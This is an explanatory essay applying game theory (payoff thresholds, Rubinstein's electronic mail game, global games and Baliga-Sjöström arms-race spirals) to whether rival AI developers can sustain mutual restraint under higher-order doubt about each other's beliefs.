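# Global games and higher-order doubt: whether AI rivals can keep cooperating when neither is sure what the other wants

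## The cooperation game between AI rivals and what common knowledge means

Higher-order doubt is uncertainty about what another party believes, rather than about the facts themselves. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, such doubt can decide whether two parties cooperate. Since the late 1980s, economists have tried to work out how much of it two parties can have and still cooperate. Their results matter for rivalry over artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose two developers of advanced AI, whether companies or states, would each rather hold back for the sake of safety than push ahead at full speed, provided the other holds back too. Each suspects that the other feels the same way. Both may still race only because each is not quite sure of the other, even if neither is greedy or wrong about the technology.

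### The payoff table and the confidence threshold

The two developers choose at the same time whether to race or to restrain, which means holding back development for safety. The table lists the first developer's payoff before the second's. Payoffs are relative to the outcome in which both race, which scores 0.

| | Second restrains | Second races |
|---|---|---|
| **First restrains** | V, V | −L, T |
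| **First races** | T, −L | 0, 0 |

Each rival gets V if both hold back. A rival that races alone gets T (for temptation), and one that holds back alone loses L. V and L are positive.

If T exceeds V, racing gives a higher payoff whether the rival restrains (T instead of V) or races (0 instead of −L). Racing is then the dominant choice, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race though both would have preferred joint restraint. If V exceeds T, each side does best by matching its rival's choice. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after hunters who can catch a rabbit alone but a stag only together. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side gains by departing on its own, and this game has two, one in which both restrain and one in which both race.

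How sure of the rival does a developer need to be? Let p be the probability it puts on the rival's restraint. Restraining then brings pV − (1 − p)L on average, and racing brings pT. Restraint is at least as good when

pV − (1 − p)L ≥ pT,

which rearranges to

p ≥ p* = L / (V − T + L).

p* is the confidence threshold. If T and L are both 6 and V is 10, the threshold is 6/10, so a developer should restrain itself only if it thinks the rival is at least 60 percent likely to do the same. If V is 20, the threshold drops to 6/20, or 30 percent. At V = 60 it is 10 percent, and it stays above zero for any finite V.

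In a symmetric two-player game such as this one, the risk-dominant choice is the one that does best when the rival is equally likely to choose either action. Restraint is risk-dominant when p* is below one half, or equivalently when V > T + L. With T = L = 6, the threshold is V = 12, so restraint is risk-dominant at V = 20, but racing is risk-dominant at V = 10, even though both developers would be better off if both chose restraint.

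### Drexler's argument from abundance

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk in London, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could make the gains from cooperation so large that fighting over shares would no longer be worthwhile. A 2024 essay with the same title sets out the reasoning more fully. Two parties each begin with half of all resources, and value rises with the logarithm of resources, so every tenfold increase adds the same value. If the total grows by 50 percent and one party takes nine tenths of it, the other ends up much poorer than it began. If the total grows a thousandfold and one party takes nine tenths, the other still has 200 times its original holding. An even split of this larger total gives each party the value of three tenfold increases, and taking nine tenths instead adds only about a quarter of the value of one more.

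On a strictly logarithmic scale, the bonus for greed is as large in a rich world as in a poor one, because going from 50 to 90 percent multiplies a party's holdings by 1.8 whatever the total. T therefore stays slightly above V. Drexler acknowledges this difficulty in a footnote and replies that people judge outcomes relative to their current position. Someone living on $100,000 a year will care far more about reaching $200,000 than about whether a windfall comes to $100 million or $200 million.

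The risk of conflict is the stronger part of the case. Suppose that an attempt to take 90 percent can fail, and that failure leaves the party that tried it with what it had at the start. On the logarithmic scale, with growth of 50 percent, the attempt is better than an even split unless the chance of failure is above roughly 59 percent. With thousandfold growth, the even split is better if the chance of failure is above 8 percent. Abundance increases what a greedy party could lose, and if failure can also mean war or general destruction, as Drexler supposes, the attempt looks even worse.

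Drexler later put figures on the game in *Coercive Cooperation* (2025). Mutual cooperation brings each state +95, dominating alone brings +100, losing brings −100, and a mutual bid for domination brings both "±100?". Drexler writes that states would cooperate given mutual confidence and informed, rational choice. If the figures are taken literally and the uncertain ±100 is averaged to zero, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because 100 is more than 95. It becomes an assurance game if a lone bid for domination has more than a 2.5 percent chance of ending at −100, because T then falls below 95. The threshold for cooperating is still high because L remains 100. If the bid fails one time in ten, T is 80 and p* is 100/115, or about 0.87. Abundance on this scale therefore makes cooperation possible but still risky. That may be why Drexler gives so much attention to verifiable defensive weapons,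 which would reduce the loss from trusting the wrong rival.

Drexler concedes that the argument has limits. Some people want rank or power over others, and growth cannot give everyone more of either. The narrow gap between 95 and 100 counts only material welfare, not any satisfaction a state might take in crushing an enemy or recovering lost territory.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

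Several writers think T is the larger number. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lag of months could become permanent, and that any arms control agreement would be unstable because it would be too easy to break out of. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the policy research institute RAND, starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation yields the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds destabilizing "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes a prospect only in the last version, which includes mounting risks to both sides from misuse, proliferation and AI that does not do what its makers intend.

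*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, an earlier RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries seeking artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thought in most or all economic and military tasks. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that keeps to its baseline pace while the other accelerates arrives first with probability x, which is less than one half. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by g = (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if g is greater than c, but if c is greater than g, holding back together is also an equilibrium.

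If we measure these payoffs relative to the outcome in which both accelerate, they match the table above exactly, with V = c and T = L = g, so the confidence threshold is g/c. The two worked cases then have a racing edge worth 6 and a loss of 10 or 20 from the shared danger. Drexler attributes V to having a great deal to share, whereas here restraint is valuable because racing is dangerous, even if there is little to share. The calculation is the same for both.

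A 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, derives a similar boundary from q, the probability that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. Let W be the value of winning and D the size of the loss if control fails. Building while the rival pauses is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative once q exceeds W/(W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10 percent risk, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The post disputes the commentator Hunter Ash's claim that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 percent. That claim holds only for someone to whom catastrophe is no worse than victory is good. A commenter on the post objected that W could be enormous for some decision-makers, since they may expect superintelligence to save them from aging and death.

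The post is also right that the harm of losing to a rival does not affect the crossover. This answers Aschenbrenner only in part, because that harm does affect p*, how confident a developer must be that its rival will hold back before holding back is its own best choice. Suppose catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and defeat is as bad as victory is good. At a 12 percent risk of catastrophe, the game is already an assurance game, but p* is about 0.81. At 20 percent, it is 0.44. So at some risk levels the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, but a developer with ordinary doubts about its rival still does best to race.

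Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that watching what developers do cannot settle which game they are in. The fact that many groups are building AI very fast does not establish that speed serves their interests, just as many cities dragging wooden horses through their gates would not prove that the horses hold treasure. The table also shows that racing is the best reply to a racing rival in both games, so two developers racing is consistent with either.

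If T exceeds V, racing is best whatever an AI believes about its rival, so doubt about the rival matters only when V is larger.

### Types, beliefs and common knowledge

Two bakers on the same street, Rosa and Karim, must each decide whether to close on Sundays. If both close, both get a day of rest and keep their customers. If only one closes, that baker loses trade to the other. A solvent baker has the payoffs of the case with V = 10, and so needs to be 60 percent confident that the other will close before closing too. A baker in debt needs every sale and will open regardless. The indebted baker corresponds to a committed racer among AI developers, which races whatever its rival does.

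A player's type consists of the player's payoffs and beliefs, which the rival cannot see directly. The idea goes back to John Harsanyi. *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions* credits him with first showing, in 1967, how to treat games with hidden information mathematically. To predict what each type will do, game theorists eliminate dominated choices step by step. A choice is dominated when some other choice does better whatever the rival does. A sensible player never makes a dominated choice, so a rival who understands this can disregard it, and that may make another choice dominated.

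If both bakers are solvent, and everything about them is in the open, this procedure never gets started. Closing is best against closing and opening is best against opening, so both outcomes survive. Doubt gives the procedure somewhere to begin. An indebted baker opens; that much is certain. Now suppose that Rosa is solvent but thinks there is an even chance that Karim is in debt. Even if a solvent Karim would always close, the probability of his closing is at most 0.5, short of the 0.6 she needs, and she opens. (Had V been 20, her threshold would have been 0.3, and the elimination would have stopped before reaching her.)

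Suppose instead that Rosa has seen Karim's accounts and knows he is solvent, but thinks it 70 percent likely that he sees a 50 percent chance that she is in debt. If he does, he will open, for the reason just given. Rosa therefore puts the chance that he closes at 30 percent at most, and she opens in this case too. She opens on Sunday even if Karim has in fact seen her accounts and each baker knows the other is solvent, because she doesn't know that he has seen them.

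In the earlier version Rosa doubts Karim's payoffs, while in the later one she doubts only his beliefs. In the later version, looking at his books again wouldn't help her, because she needs evidence that he has looked at hers. Her estimate of Karim's finances is a first-order belief. Her estimate of what he thinks about her finances is a higher-order belief, as is her estimate of what he thinks she thinks about his, and so on.

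AI rivals face both kinds of doubt. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), Drexler says a state is uncertain about, among other things, what capabilities an adversary has developed and what the adversary knows about the state's own. Drexler also warns that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another. A developer may be quite confident that its rival would prefer joint restraint and still worry that the rival has misread the developer's latest data center.

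Common knowledge removes every doubt of this kind. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits David Lewis with the first full philosophical analysis, in 1969, and lists Robert Aumann's 1976 definition among those that followed independently. Liang's lecture notes, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), give the usual formal treatment. Each player sorts the possible states of the world into groups and can tell only which group contains the true state. A player knows a fact if it holds in every state of that group.

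One of Liang's examples has six states. The first player can distinguish only the groups {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}, and the second only {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5} and {6}. The fact they may know is that the state is 3 or higher. In state 4 both players know it, but the second cannot exclude state 3, where the first would not know it, and so does not know that the first knows. In state 5 both know the fact and both know that both know. But the first player cannot exclude state 4, and so does not know that the second knows that the first knows. The fact is common knowledge only in state 6, where both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Someone who checked only whether each player knew the fact would see no difference between states 4, 5 and 6.

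Liang also gives an equivalent definition of common knowledge that avoids checking endless layers of who knows what. A public event is one that cannot happen without everyone knowing that it has happened. A fact is common knowledge if such an event has occurred and its occurrence guarantees that everyone knows the fact. If an accountant privately assures each baker that the other is solvent, each has a private signal that leaves open what the other knows. If the accountant reads both sets of books aloud with Rosa and Karim in the room, the signal is public and settles every layer at once. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, found in two studies that people treat public events as grounds for mutual understanding of any depth, though they sometimes take this inference too far.

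Some who want AI rivals to cooperate have asked for something like common knowledge. Drexler hoped in 2018 for policies prepared in advance, "with everyone knowing that everyone else knows" that they were worth adopting. Abraham and colleagues write that even rivals whose interests agree will need ways to establish common knowledge and to verify each other's commitments. But their model assumes complete information, so it cannot show how much cooperation would survive with less. Theorists have given three answers to that question. Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game of 1989 supports the most pessimistic, that a small doubt far up the chain of knowledge about each other's knowledge can destroy cooperation that both players want. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, who introduced global games in 1993, showed that when private judgments of the payoffs are slightly noisy, only one outcome may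 be possible, and whether it is restraint or racing depends on the stakes. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, also in 1989, replaced "knows" with "thinks at least p likely" throughout the chain. On their account, this shared confidence, called common p-belief, can sustain restraint without common knowledge if p is high enough.

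## The electronic mail game, in which one unconfirmed message undoes cooperation

### Two generals and a messenger

Computer scientists encountered the problem of unconfirmed messages before economists did. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) credits the coordinated attack problem to Gray (1978). In this problem, two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops above an enemy in the valley. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour to cross and may get lost or be captured. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. The puzzle is how long the generals need to arrange an attack on a night when the messenger gets through every time.

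The two generals never manage to coordinate their attack. General A proposes attacking at dawn and B receives the message, but A does not know that, so B sends an acknowledgment. Now B does not know whether the acknowledgment arrived, and he knows that A will not attack without it. If A acknowledges the acknowledgment, A does not know whether that message arrived.

Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number of deliveries is enough. With no deliveries, B has never heard of the plan. Suppose that k deliveries are too few but k + 1 are enough. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would attack even if it had not. Since the generals only attack together, the other must also attack without receiving it. So k deliveries would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

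Each delivered message adds one level to what the generals know about each other's knowledge, but they need every level to be certain of attacking together. *Common knowledge revisited* gives the general theorem that when delivery is not guaranteed, communication cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so anyway. Guaranteed delivery does not solve the problem if the timing is uncertain. If an undated message takes either no time or one second to arrive, and the two sides share no clock, each further level of knowledge takes another second to establish, so the generals cannot reach every level in a finite time.

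The generals, though, will attack only if they are certain the other will too, which makes their confidence threshold 1 in the terms of the payoff table. A general who would accept a 90 percent chance of the other attacking could attack after a single message, if the messenger gets through nine times in ten. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* notes that the chance of a lost message is often hard to quantify in the situations behind the puzzle, which may be why the original version has no probabilities. Cooperation still fails in Rubinstein's electronic mail game, which has both probabilities and payoffs.

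### The proof, one message at a time

In a version of the game played by two AI developers, the world is in one of two states, each with probability one half. In the abundant state, advanced AI produces so much that the assurance game applies. In the scarce state, racing is the dominant strategy for both developers. Only the first developer learns which state holds.

If the state is abundant, the first developer's computer automatically sends a message to the second's, which automatically confirms receipt. The first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message is lost with probability e, independently of the others, so the exchange eventually stops. If the state is scarce, the computers send nothing. Each developer then sees how many messages its own computer has sent and chooses whether to restrain or race. In this example e is 0.1, and the other values are the same as in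 the earlier case, with T and L at 6, V at 10 and a confidence threshold of 60 percent.

If the second developer has received no message, either the state is scarce (prior probability 0.5) or it is abundant and the first message was lost (0.05). The first developer certainly races in the scarce state, so the chance that it restrains is at most 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. The second developer therefore races.

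Next take a first developer that has sent one message and had no reply. It knows that the state is abundant. The silence has two possible explanations: its message went missing, which had probability e, or the message arrived and the reply went missing, which had probability (1 − e)e. Given the silence, the probability that its own message failed is

e / (e + (1 − e)e) = 1 / (2 − e),

which is 0.526 at e = 0.1. In that case the second developer has received nothing and, as we have just seen, races. Even if the second would restrain after receiving the message, the chance of its restraint is only 0.474. Restraining is then worth 0.474 × 10 − 0.526 × 6, or about 1.6, while racing is worth 0.474 × 6, or about 2.8. The first developer races.

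Suppose the message did arrive. The second developer knows that the state is abundant and that the first knows it too. It has sent a reply and heard nothing more. By the same arithmetic, its reply probably went missing, which leaves the first developer in the position described in the previous paragraph, where it races. So the second races as well. A first developer that has sent two messages likewise infers that the second has probably sent only one, so it races too, and the argument repeats for any number of messages. In Liang's induction, if everyone who has sent fewer than t messages plays safe, then so does everyone who has sent t.

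After a long exchange of messages, both developers know that restraint would be better for both, and each knows that the other knows it, and so on for dozens of levels, but they still race. Rubinstein thought this result was highly counterintuitive, according to *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017).

A more reliable channel makes the exchange longer but does not solve the problem. The computers send 1/e messages on average, so 10 at e = 0.1 and 100 at e = 0.01. However rare losses are, every exchange ends with each developer's own last message unanswered, which means that either that message or the reply to it was lost. A reply can be lost only if the message before it arrived, so the developer's own message is always slightly more likely to be the one lost. The probability that it was is 0.5025 at e = 0.01, and it is still above one half when e is one in a million.

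When e is exactly zero, the abundant state is common knowledge and joint restraint is an equilibrium, but joint restraint is not an equilibrium at any positive e. Liang notes that one can question how surprising this is. Rubinstein regarded a high message count as intuitively close to common knowledge, but even a tiny e creates an endless series of situations that the players cannot fully tell apart, none of which exists when e is zero. Under common p-belief, the measure of shared confidence that Monderer and Samet proposed, even a long exchange of messages is not close to common knowledge.

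### How much the proof depends on the stakes

The induction needs a developer with an unanswered message to be too unsure to restrain. Its confidence is at most (1 − e)/(2 − e), so the argument goes through only if

p* > (1 − e) / (2 − e).

The right-hand side is 0.474 at e = 0.1 and approaches one half as the channel improves. The threshold is above it at V = 10, where it is 0.6, but at V = 20 the threshold is 0.3, which is below it, so the proof fails at its second step. For e = 0.1, the table shows the highest probability the developer could reasonably assign to the rival's restraint when V = 10, and the probability it assigns in an equilibrium where restraint survives when V = 20.

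| Developer's position | Chance rival restrains, V = 10 | Choice (needs 0.6) | Chance rival restrains, V = 20 | Choice (needs 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, received nothing | 0.09 | Race | 0.09 | Race |
| First, sent one message, no reply | 0.474 | Race | 0.474 | Restrain |
| Second, sent one reply, no answer | 0.474 | Race | 1 | Restrain |
| First, sent two messages, second unanswered | 0.474 | Race | 1 | Restrain |

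At V = 20, the first developer restrains whenever the state is abundant, and the second restrains if it has received at least one message. Both restrain in nine abundant cases out of ten. In the tenth, the first message is lost, and the first developer restrains alone and loses 6. The developers cannot sustain a plan to wait for more messages. If both planned to restrain only after sending five, a developer that had sent four would see a 47 percent chance that its rival had sent five, which is high enough for it to restrain at four. The same reasoning lowers the requirement to the first message. Racing at every message count is also an equilibrium, because a developer that expects its rival to do so does best to race.

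Rubinstein's payoffs satisfy the condition. In Liang's account, two players who take the risky action together in the right state gain M each, a player who takes it alone loses L, and the safe action in that state yields zero. V is therefore M, T is zero and p* is L/(M + L). Rubinstein assumes that L is larger than M, which puts p* above one half and guarantees the collapse at every loss rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* uses a gain of 2 and a loss of 4, and Lederman uses 1 and 2, so the threshold is two thirds in both.

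In the other state, Rubinstein's players have no dominant action, so the theorem covers only equilibria in which the informed player chooses the safe action there. Lederman makes the safe action dominant in that state, as racing is here, so the restriction is unnecessary.

So the game shows that a small doubt of this kind destroys cooperation that is not risk-dominant, or only barely so, but not that it destroys all cooperation. With T and L at 6 and e at 0.1, cooperation fails if V is below about 12.7, and this cutoff moves toward 12 as lost messages become rarer. Cooperation also fails in some models of the AI race. Drexler's figures gave a threshold of about 0.87 when a lone bid for domination fails one time in ten, and at that threshold the proof that cooperation fails holds at any rate of message loss. In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, where the threshold is g/c, restraint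 can survive only if the shared danger is at least about twice the advantage from racing.

### Messages that nobody has to answer

In Rubinstein's game, the players' computers reply automatically. In Binmore and Samuelson's *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game* (2001), players instead choose whether to send messages and whether to pay attention to them, and doing either lowers their payoff. The game then has several equilibria. In one the players ignore all messages, in another the informed player sends a single message and both act on it, and in others they exchange longer strings of messages. A test of evolutionary stability eliminates the equilibrium without communication but not those with longer strings.

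A single message works because nobody expects a reply. In the automatic game, silence lowers the first developer's confidence that its message arrived from 0.9 to 0.474. When no reply is expected, silence carries no information, so confidence stays at 0.9. That is above the 0.6 needed at V = 10, so the first developer restrains, and the second restrains if it gets the message. Here a more reliable channel does help, because confidence equals 1 − e.

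Requiring more confirmations makes joint action less likely. De Jaegher (2007), in *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game*, shows that in the longer equilibria a player acts only after receiving every message it could have received. At e = 0.1, the chance of joint action in the right state is 90 percent with one required message, 81 percent with two and 35 percent with ten. Each side may insist on ten only because it expects the other to do so. The automatic game behaves the same way if the number of messages is limited. De Jaegher and Rosenkranz (2009), in *Three is a crowd*, cite a lesson Geanakoplos drew from this in 1992, which justifies the military rule that fighter pilots confirm a message once and do not confirm the confirmation.

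De Jaegher goes further and argues that two sensible players will not get stuck in long exchanges. Suppose a player receives a confirmation of a message it never sent. Sending that confirmation lowered the sender's payoff, and a sender who meant to play safe would have had no reason to accept the loss. The receiver should therefore interpret the confirmation as an attempt to rescue the plan. Once players interpret such messages this way, equilibria with long strings of confirmations no longer hold.

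I doubt that this can reassure AI developers.

In de Jaegher's game, a player who stays safe never gains from the other's taking the risky action. In the AI race T is positive, so a developer that intends to race gains when its rival restrains, and has good reason to send a misleading message even if doing so lowers its payoff somewhat. The single-message equilibrium is also vulnerable to misleading messages. As de Jaegher describes Binmore and Samuelson's game, players can send the first message only if it is true. A developer that could announce abundance in the scarce state would do so, hoping its rival would hold back. The message therefore has to be evidence that only a truthful sender could produce. Cheap talk, meaning statements that take nothing from the sender's payoff and bind nobody, would not be enough.

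### Other routes for the message

*Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2002) found that cooperation still collapses with more realistic timing, and with more than two players who meet in public but never all together. For voluntary communication, Morris concludes only that the result may be robust. *Beneficial Long Communication in the Multi-Player Electronic Mail Game* (De Jaegher, 2015) describes the version with many players. Action succeeds only if enough of them join in, and at each stage a random group smaller than that number either receives the latest confirmation or does not. If the process can go on forever, nobody acts.

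De Jaegher gets a different answer by letting every player forward messages to every other. The number of separate message chains then grows quickly with each round, and players can agree to act once messages have arrived along just a few of them. An extra round adds another confirmation that may fail, but it also adds backup routes, which can outweigh that risk. Several AI developers with direct lines to one another would be closer to this arrangement than to Morris's.

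Unequally reliable channels can also restore cooperation between two players, a result that De Jaegher and Rosenkranz attribute to Dimitri (2004). Suppose the first developer's messages go missing 1 percent of the time and the second's 10 percent. If the first developer hears nothing, it can be about 91 percent sure that its message arrived and the reply was lost. That is enough to justify restraint at V = 10, so the chain of doubt stops at its first step. Making one channel much more reliable than the other therefore restores an equilibrium with restraint, which improving both equally does not do here.

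In an exercise in Liang's notes, the messages go through a third party. Each side's computer tells a central server if conditions on its own side are favorable. Once the server has heard from both, it notifies both, each confirms, and the cycle repeats. When a developer stops hearing from the server, one of four messages has been lost, each about equally likely if losses are rare: the server's last notice to the rival, the developer's own confirmation, the rival's confirmation, or the server's next notice to the developer. Only the first loss leaves the rival a step behind. A developer can therefore be nearly 75 percent confident that its rival has got at least as far as it has, compared with just under 50 percent on a direct line. Liang's condition for collapse is stricter as a result, with L more than three times M, which means a threshold above three quarters. With e at 0.1 the confidence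 is 0.71, so at V = 10 developers that have heard from the server could show restraint where a direct exchange would have failed.

In *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game*, Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2018) let each player privately observe the other's message count, though with a small probability the reading is one too high. A general might, for example, watch his messenger cross the first valley safely or see somebody enter the other camp. If the readings are accurate enough, many equilibria return. In some of them, one player relies mainly on its own count and the other mainly on its reading of that count, so both are in effect watching the same number. With the stakes of the V = 10 case and e at 0.1, a reading that is wrong one time in five is accurate enough. The equilibrium in which everyone plays safe also survives, so better information about the other side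 makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### Whether both sides must be known to be rational

All these calculations assume common knowledge that both players are rational, in the sense that they choose whatever has the highest expected payoff. Lederman objects to this assumption and shows that without it, rational players can cooperate after finitely many messages. Most people would think a general absurd if he told the queen that he did not attack because seventeen messages were not quite enough, and Lederman cites experiments in which many participants do cooperate after a few messages.

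The model includes a slightly irrational type of informed player, which takes the risky action as soon as it has sent one message, although the odds are against it. Suppose the second AI developer has received one message and thinks it 60 percent likely that the first is of this type, and otherwise a rational type that restrains only after sending two messages. The chance that the first restrains is then 15/19, or 0.79, which is enough for the second to restrain at V = 10. A rational first developer that expects the second to restrain after receiving one message can then restrain once it has sent two. Lederman notes that the players can still cooperate when the model is extended to make them sure of each other's rationality to any finite number of levels.

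This weakens the claim that cooperation needs common knowledge, but it helps AI rivals only if their doubts about each other favor restraint. The second developer holds back because it suspects that the first is more willing to hold back than its interests justify. If it suspected instead that the first would race even when it would do better by holding back, that doubt would give the second a reason to race.

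## How a few rivals who will always race can make everyone race

A developer may suspect that its rival would race no matter what anyone else did. This suspicion can stop developers from holding back, even if every message between them arrives and the suspicion is probably wrong.

### Schelling's burglar

The economist Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether two rational sides could reason their way into a war that neither wanted. Schelling (1980) illustrates the worry in *The Strategy of Conflict* with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be glad if the burglar left. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects the burglar to shoot, and so on. Each of these thoughts gives one of them a reason to shoot first.

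Schelling then looked for a model in which small chances of attack grow in this way. The simplest one did not produce the effect, because the risk either stayed where it started or jumped to certainty. In that model, each side has some chance of attacking irrationally or by accident, and both sides know both chances. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. If both chances are 20 percent, each side still does best to hold back. Both sides can work this out, so neither has any further reason to fear the other. If either chance rises above one half, both sides attack.

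To make fear build up gradually, Schelling had to add something to the model, such as plain nervousness or a warning system that sometimes mistakes seagulls for aircraft. A side that grows more afraid of attack will set its alarm to go off on less evidence. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other side more to fear.

### Hidden costs and the spread of fear

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that the compounding can arise without nervousness or false alarms, when neither side knows the other's payoffs. In its model, two states decide at the same time whether to build new weapons, which is equivalent to racing. Each state's payoffs are as follows.

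| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 0 | −d |
| **Race** | μ − c | −c |

Racing costs a state c, and only that state knows its c. A state that races while the other restrains gains μ, and the one that restrains loses d, which is larger than μ. Both states know μ, d and the distribution from which each c is drawn. Besides money, c can include moral objections or other goals a leader would have to give up, and for an AI developer it would include any shared abundance that racing puts at risk. Measured from the outcome in which both race, as in the earlier payoff table, V is c, T is μ and L is d − c. A developer whose c is below μ is a committed racer.

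Let q be the chance that the rival races. Restraining then brings −qd on average, and racing brings (1 − q)μ − c. Racing is better when

c < μ + q(d − μ).

Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, μ is 0.1 and d is 0.9. One developer in ten has a cost below 0.1 and races whatever its rival does. Every other developer therefore faces at least a 10 percent chance of a racing rival, and by the rule it should race if its own cost is below 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.18. Now 18 percent of developers race, which raises the cutoff to 0.244, so still more developers race. The table shows the share of developers that race at successive steps of this reasoning, for this case and two others.

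| Step of reasoning | Costs 0 to 1, d = 0.9 | Costs 0 to 1, d = 1 | Costs 0 to 2, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed racers only | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| After one step | 18% | 19% | 7% |
| After two steps | 24% | 27% | 8% |
| After five steps | 37% | 47% | 8% |
| After twenty steps | 50% | 89% | 8% |
| Final share | 50% | 100% | 8% |

In the first case, racing stops spreading once half of the developers race. Four fifths of those racing would have shown restraint if they had been sure their rivals would too. If two developers are drawn at random, both show restraint only a quarter of the time.

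The spread ends there because some developers will not race at all. With d at 0.9, a developer whose cost is above 0.9 does better to restrain even against a certain racer. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, show that such types put a limit on the fear. For costs spread evenly from 0 to some maximum C above d, the final cutoff is

μC / (C − (d − μ)),

which comes to 0.5 here. Reassurance spreads downward from the peaceful end of the range just as fear spreads upward from the other, and the two meet at the cutoff. Once d reaches 1, no developer restrains unconditionally and nothing stops the fear.

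### When an arms race is certain

The general condition for a certain arms race concerns the distribution of costs. Let F(c) be the share of types whose cost is at or below c, and suppose that even the highest cost is less than d. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible c,

then every type races in the only equilibrium, however small μ is, as long as it is above zero. They call this the multiplier condition. It means that a developer who expects everyone with a lower cost to race will always find that reason enough to race too. Evenly spread costs satisfy the condition. It fails if low-cost types are sufficiently rare, and in that case, for small enough μ, there is an equilibrium in which some types restrain.

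A small change in d can greatly change how many developers race. If costs range from 0 to 1 and 1 percent are committed racers, about 9 percent of developers race at d = 0.9, but all developers race at d = 1.

This result is worse for cooperation than that of the electronic mail game, where restraint survived if it was risk-dominant by a clear margin. When d is 1, two developers with costs of 0.8 both race, even though restraint is clearly risk-dominant between them. Each needs to be only about 22 percent confident that the other will hold back for restraint to be the better choice. Risk dominance doesn't protect restraint here because the two costs are independent. A developer can't infer anything about its rival's cost from its own, whereas in global games the players' judgments of the payoffs are correlated.

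But the result requires a lot of uncertainty. If d is 1 and each developer is 95 percent sure its rival's cost lies between 0.5 and 0.7, at most 5 percent of types have costs below 0.5. That is far fewer than the condition requires, so the chain breaks. It can also break if only one developer becomes transparent. Suppose costs range from 0 to 1, d is 1, 10 percent of developers are committed racers, and one developer's cost becomes common knowledge and is above 0.19. There is then an equilibrium in which that developer restrains, and its rival also restrains unless the rival is a committed racer. The transparent developer still faces a 10 percent chance of a committed racer, but that alone is not enough to make it race, and its rival no longer has to wonder what it will do. Four developers in five have costs above 0.19, so most could in principle benefit from becoming transparent first.

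The spread of racing also depends on intermediate types. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) analyzes a game with two types, normal players and players who are always aggressive. Joint restraint is an equilibrium if each player puts the chance of facing an aggressive type at no more than 1 − p*. At V = 10 that limit is 40 percent, so a 10 percent share of committed racers would not prevent cooperation. As with the two bakers, though, both players have to trust each other.

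Restraint is easier when developers move in turn. If one developer chooses first and the other sees the choice correctly, the first can choose restraint at V = 10 as long as the chance that the second is a committed racer is below 62.5 percent. A normal second developer will match whatever it sees, so the first has nothing to gain by racing. The advantage of moving in turn disappears if the second developer often mistakes restraint for racing.

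Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite Kydd's argument that spirals between states seeking only security are probably a small share of observed conflicts, especially as information improves. They reply that this need not be true when the game repeats and neither side knows how the other perceived its earlier moves. Baliga and Sjöström's model shows that fear is enough to cause a race under certain distributions of costs, but it does not show that AI developers' costs are distributed that way.

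### Doubt about whether a rival values abundance

If racing endangers a shared prize, a larger prize raises the cost of racing for any developer that cares about it. The last column of the table doubles the range of costs, so that it runs from 0 to 2, and keeps μ and d the same. The share of committed racers falls from 10 to 5 percent, but the total share that races falls much further, from 50 to about 8 percent. Each committed racer originally caused four others to race, whereas now it takes three to cause two others to race. More than half of developers now have costs above 0.9 and would restrain even against a racer.

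So abundance can work without winning over every possible rival. It only has to leave fewer rivals almost indifferent between racing and restraining, because the fear spreads through them. The example also assumes that abundance increases what a developer loses by racing but not what it loses by being defeated. If d doubles too, to 1.8, a third of developers race. If μ doubles as well, the share returns to one half, because everything in the game has only changed scale.

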